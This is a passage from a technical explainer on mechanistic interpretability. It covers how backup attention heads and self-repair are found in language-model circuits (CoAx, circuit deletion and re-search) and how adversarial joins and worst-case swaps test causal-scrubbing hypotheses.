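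*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* also sorted the connections in circuits that ACDC found for the indirect-object task. AND gates nearly always combined inputs from heads with different functions, such as detecting a repeated name and acting on it. OR gates usually joined functions in nearby layers, as one might expect if substitutes sit close to the components they can replace. ADDER gates spanned the longest distances and relied more on MLPs.

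But running both tests still misses a backup that is inactive in the normal run. In the model with a primary component P = 3*s* and a backup K = 0.7(3*s* − P), K writes 0 on every ordinary prompt, original or altered. Corrupting or restoring K therefore replaces 0 with 0, and K has an effect only once P is removed.

### Removing the main components first

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, or CoAx, looks for backups like K in four steps:

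1. Choose a primary set *S*, such as the three name movers.
2. Remove each remaining head from the intact model, one at a time, and measure how much the output changes.
3. Remove all of *S*, then repeat the single removals and measure how much further the output changes.
4. Rank the heads by how much their effect grew.

The score for a head *u* is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

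Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits when the researcher removes *u* from the intact model, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change when *S* has already been removed. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change by taking the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary for each prompt, weighting each token by its probability in the intact run, and then averaging over prompts. Raising every logit equally doesn't affect the probabilities, and $\mathcal{E}$ counts it as zero because the changes have no variance. The score can be computed without knowing the right answer to each prompt.

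In the two-component model, removing K from the intact model does nothing, but after the researcher sets P to zero, removing K lowers the margin from 2.1 to 0. If the right and wrong answers are the only two tokens, K's score is about 0.20. The eraser N = −0.7P shows the opposite pattern. Removing N from the intact model changes the margin by 2.1, but removing it after P has no effect because zeroing P leaves nothing to erase, so N's score is about −0.91.

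K and N both produce a self-repair of 2.1, yet CoAx ranks them at opposite ends. It finds components that take over and tends to miss those that stop interfering, so it is good for finding backups but gives an incomplete account of self-repair. It probably ranks negative head 10.7 low, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effect of removing 10.7 shrank once the name movers were gone. By contrast, a ranking by the change in each head's direct contribution repeatedly put 10.7 in the top eight.

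The search takes only 283 passes over the prompts to cover the 141 heads outside the primary set. Testing each of those heads in combination with each name mover separately would take 567.

### How well the ranking finds known backups

The paper scores each ranking by its ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. On the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues identified, ranking by single ablation got 0.33, below the 0.5 that a random ranking gets. The best baseline, a gradient-based method called AtP* that is designed to allow for self-repair, got 0.82. CoAx got 0.91 and placed six of the eight heads in its top 20, where a random ranking would place about one.

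The comparison with AtP* isn't quite fair, because CoAx received the list of name movers and AtP* did not. Another gradient method scored 0.63 even with the list. The researchers concluded that the list alone wasn't enough and that the older methods failed because they treat importance as a sum of separate contributions.

Later measurements in a revised set-up, which reads all the logits at the answer position, point to a different explanation:

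| Ranking method | Before removal | After removal | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtP* | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Ablation, as in CoAx | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

AtP* does as well as CoAx once researchers subtract its pre-removal scores from its post-removal scores. Comparing scores before and after the removal seems to matter most, and researchers can do this with more than one measure of importance.

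Using Wang and colleagues' labels as the reference is also slightly circular, since they found the backup heads by removing the name movers. The CoAx researchers therefore made a second reference set from the intact model alone, choosing heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the normal run. Three of the five heads in this set were already on the original list. CoAx scored 0.98 on this set and single ablation scored 0.44. One of the two new heads was 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues also labelled a backup.

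Heads that are active when the name movers are active are good candidates for backups, even before any ablation. Ranking heads by this correlation scored 0.92 on the original list. These backups can therefore be found without CoAx, but a correlation can't show that a head does anything when the name movers fail.

### Checking the candidates

To test that directly, the researchers removed the name movers and froze the candidate heads at their activations from the intact run, so the candidates couldn't respond to the removal. This eliminated 55% of the self-repair, while freezing a matched random set eliminated none, which is good evidence that the candidates cause much of the repair. But the size of the loss alone doesn't show which heads are backups. In the revised set-up, freezing the top eight CoAx heads lowered the logit difference by 0.90, while freezing the eight heads most correlated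 with the name movers lowered it by 1.97.

The documented backups also responded gradually. When the researchers weakened the name movers by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the backups' average output grew by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. This fits a graded backup better than one that switches on all at once, although an average could again hide sudden changes on individual prompts.

Completing the circuit gave a more awkward result. The researchers added eight heads to a circuit without backups, then compared its response to losing the name movers with the full model's response. A smaller gap is better:

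| Heads added | Gap | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0 |
| Eight random heads | 0.50 | 0.25 on average |
| Largest effect after removal | 0.18 | 1 |
| CoAx | 0.24 | 4 |
| The documented backups | 0.30 | 8 |

The smallest gap came from the heads with the largest effect after the removal, whether or not that effect had grown. Only one of them was a documented backup, and freezing them reduced performance by just 0.03. A circuit can therefore respond correctly to one removal while containing mostly the wrong heads. Completeness has to hold for many removals before it is good evidence of which components belong.

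CoAx can also help a researcher who wants to disable a behaviour. Removing the name movers alone lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 97%. Removing the CoAx candidates as well lowered it to 70%, close to the 72% from removing the documented backups instead. But removing random heads along with the name movers lowered it to 81%, so some of the extra damage comes just from removing more of the model.

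### Other circuits and the need for a primary set

No other circuit has a documented list of backup heads, so the researchers tested CoAx on induction by measuring the damage from removing heads. In eight models from six families, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads that CoAx selected. This worsened the models' predictions of repeated text 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as removing the same four heads with ten random ones.

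This shows that the method finds influential heads in other models, but not that it finds hidden ones better than other methods. AtP* did about as well on average, with a ratio of 6.9 against 6.7 for CoAx, and taking the next-strongest induction heads did better in three of the eight models. The researchers suggest that induction heads share the work while they are all active, so they aren't hidden.

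In a broader test with four kinds of primary heads, the CoAx score only weakly predicted how much repair each head did. The average rank correlation was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.20. The method is probably better at listing candidate heads than at measuring how much each contributes.

CoAx's score for finding the backups also depends heavily on the primary set, and fell from 0.91 to 0.60 when CoAx had to select its own. A partial set can be enough, since a single name mover gave 0.94 in the revised set-up. But if a researcher's hypothesis about the main heads is wrong, CoAx will list backups for something else. Starting from the circuit's induction heads gave 0.36, and adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the score to 0.74.

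### Searching again after removing a circuit

A researcher can delete a whole circuit and search the remaining network for another, instead of looking for individual backups. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) tried this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, on the distinction between living agents and inanimate causes. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with something like "storm".

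They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B with EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate the importance of each connection. To score a circuit, they ran the model on the altered prompt, gave the circuit's connections their activations from the original prompt, and measured how much of the difference between the two prompts this restored. In each model, they kept the smallest circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference.

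They then deleted all the connections in that circuit and ran the search again. The best new circuit restored 0.04% of the difference in GPT-2 and even less in the larger models. When they deleted only the 20 most important connections, the best new circuits restored between 1.6% and 5.6%.

This is evidence that there is no compact backup that the same search could find. Punzo and colleagues point out that there might still be a backup that depends on many more connections, or one that can be found only with different data or a different measure of success.

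A backup could also fail because it shares an early step with the deleted circuit. The connection from the input to the first MLP was among the most important and seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. A backup for one of the later steps would probably need that information too. Similarly, the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit depend on the S-inhibition heads. Someone who deleted the S-inhibition heads along with the name movers and searched again could wrongly conclude that the name movers have no backups. Deleting one stage at a time would be a better test.

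The second search also adds less than it seems to, because it could choose only from 20 connections that the researchers had already corrupted together. When they did so and left the rest of the model intact, the model kept only 1.4% to 5.6% of the difference. That first result is arguably more informative, because later components could have compensated and apparently didn't.

### Joining two hypotheses

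All these tests target components that take over when others fail. Components that cancel each other in the normal run need a different approach, and the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proposes letting an adversary add to the hypothesis. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important.

The proposal treats a hypothesis as a rule for which swaps are allowed, where a swap replaces an activation with the one from another input. Joining two hypotheses allows a swap only if both allow it, so the joined hypothesis preserves everything that is important under either one. The adversary can therefore add claims to the researcher's hypothesis but can't remove any.

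In the three-component model, A writes 3*s*, B writes 2*s* and N writes −2*s*. The researcher proposes {A}, so the test may swap both B and N. An adversary who claims that B matters forbids swaps of B, which turns the hypothesis into {A, B}:

| Adversary adds | Mean margin | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 100% |
| B | 5 | 102% |
| N | 1 | 58% |
| B and N | 3 | 100% |

Adding B moves the mean margin from 3 to 5, which exposes the omission. The best addition depends on the measure, since adding B hardly changes the loss recovered but adding N lowers it to 58%. Adding both completes the hypothesis but changes neither measure. The adversary therefore has to look for an addition that stops the omitted components from cancelling out, not simply the one that makes the hypothesis true.

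The adversary can also require certain parts to take their replacements from the same input, which counters hypotheses that benefit from independent draws. In the parenthesis checker, an adversary could remove the benefit of drawing on four strings by requiring one string per position.

However, joining doesn't find dormant backups. If the researcher proposes {P} and the adversary adds K, the margin stays at 3, because the adversary tests whether the hypothesis explains the normal run, and K writes 0 on every input in that run.

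### The hash game

The hash game shows how an addition can catch a false hypothesis that scores too well. The rewards for guessing the last bit of the hash are:

| Mode | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The two modes are equally common. Guessing has an expected reward of 0.5 in easy mode and −5 in hard mode, so the model guesses only in easy mode. Resampling under the false hypothesis that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode raises the mean score from 0.25 to 2.625, because hard inputs receive matching guesses from easy ones, each worth 10 in hard mode instead of 2.

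An adversary now adds the claim that the mode matters. The joined hypothesis permits swaps only between inputs with the same mode and the same hypothesised output. Hard inputs score 0 again, easy inputs score 0.5, and the mean returns to 0.25. The drop of 2.375 shows that the original score depended on ignoring the mode.

But the joined hypothesis still includes the false claim that the model computes hashes in hard mode. No further addition can expose it, because the model now gives the same output before and after every permitted swap. In the extreme case, a researcher could claim that every detail of every input matters. This hypothesis would permit no swaps, match the model perfectly and leave the adversary nothing to add. The appendix suggests limiting how much a hypothesis can restrict the swaps, but leaves open how to reward specific explanations.

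### Choosing the worst swap

A stricter test would let the adversary choose the replacements. If a hypothesis says that certain swaps are harmless, even the most damaging of them should be harmless. Joining, by contrast, narrows the set of permitted swaps but still draws from it at random.

The two false hypotheses from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* show the difference. In the XOR example, the model returns the first bit, but the hypothesis is that only the second matters. An adversary can add the claim that the first bit matters when the second is 0. This removes the swaps that raised the error but keeps those that lowered it, so the mean error falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which exposes the mistake.

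No addition of this kind works in the sum example, where the model adds 2 to the right total and the hypothesis ignores a last term of +1 or −1. The scrubbed error is 2 + *z′* − *z*, which is never negative. No matter how the adversary divides the inputs into groups, *z′* and *z* have the same average within each group, so the mean error stays at 2. An adversary that can choose the replacement can raise the mean error to 3 by always using +1.

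The worst swap has its own drawback, which appears in the model with an unexplained wobble of +1 or −1:

| Hypothesis | Mean error of the model | Error after joining | Error with the worst swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, first bit ignored (false) | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1 |
| Sum, last term ignored (false) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum, wobble unexplained (true) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Choosing the worst swap catches both false hypotheses, but it penalises the true hypothesis as much as the false one about the sum. Testing the components jointly passes both false hypotheses. In either test, average absolute error doesn't distinguish a mistake about the last term from harmless noise, but squared error still does.

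### Incompatible graphs and the cost of the search

Joining two hypotheses is straightforward when both divide the model into the same parts. The researcher can add dummy nodes until the two graphs have the same shape, then label each node with the pair of values that the two interpretations give it. But causal scrubbing also lets people rewrite the model in any form that gives the same outputs, and the adversary may choose a form that doesn't fit the researcher's.

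Suppose the researcher describes a calculation in terms of two numbers, *x* and *y*, and claims that only *x* matters. The adversary rewrites it in terms of *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* and claims that only the sum matters. The researcher's rule permits changing *y* while keeping *x*, but this always changes the sum. If a swap has to satisfy both rules, neither number can change, so the test returns the model's own score.

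The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives no general way to combine such graphs and calls this "a pretty bad problem", because rewriting is so useful in practice. It credits most of the adversarial proposal to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

Even with compatible graphs, the adversary has to find the right addition. According to the appendix, there is probably no efficient procedure for rejecting every false explanation, and the problem is probably NP-hard, in which case no known method would solve every case in a reasonable time. The indirect-object circuit leaves out 118 heads. An adversary could add them one at a time in 118 tests or two at a time in 6,903, but there are about $3 \times 10^{35}$ possible sets. A hypothesis could survive all 118 single additions and still omit heads that matter only in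 combination, such as two that feed an AND gate, because adding one has no effect while the test still swaps the other.
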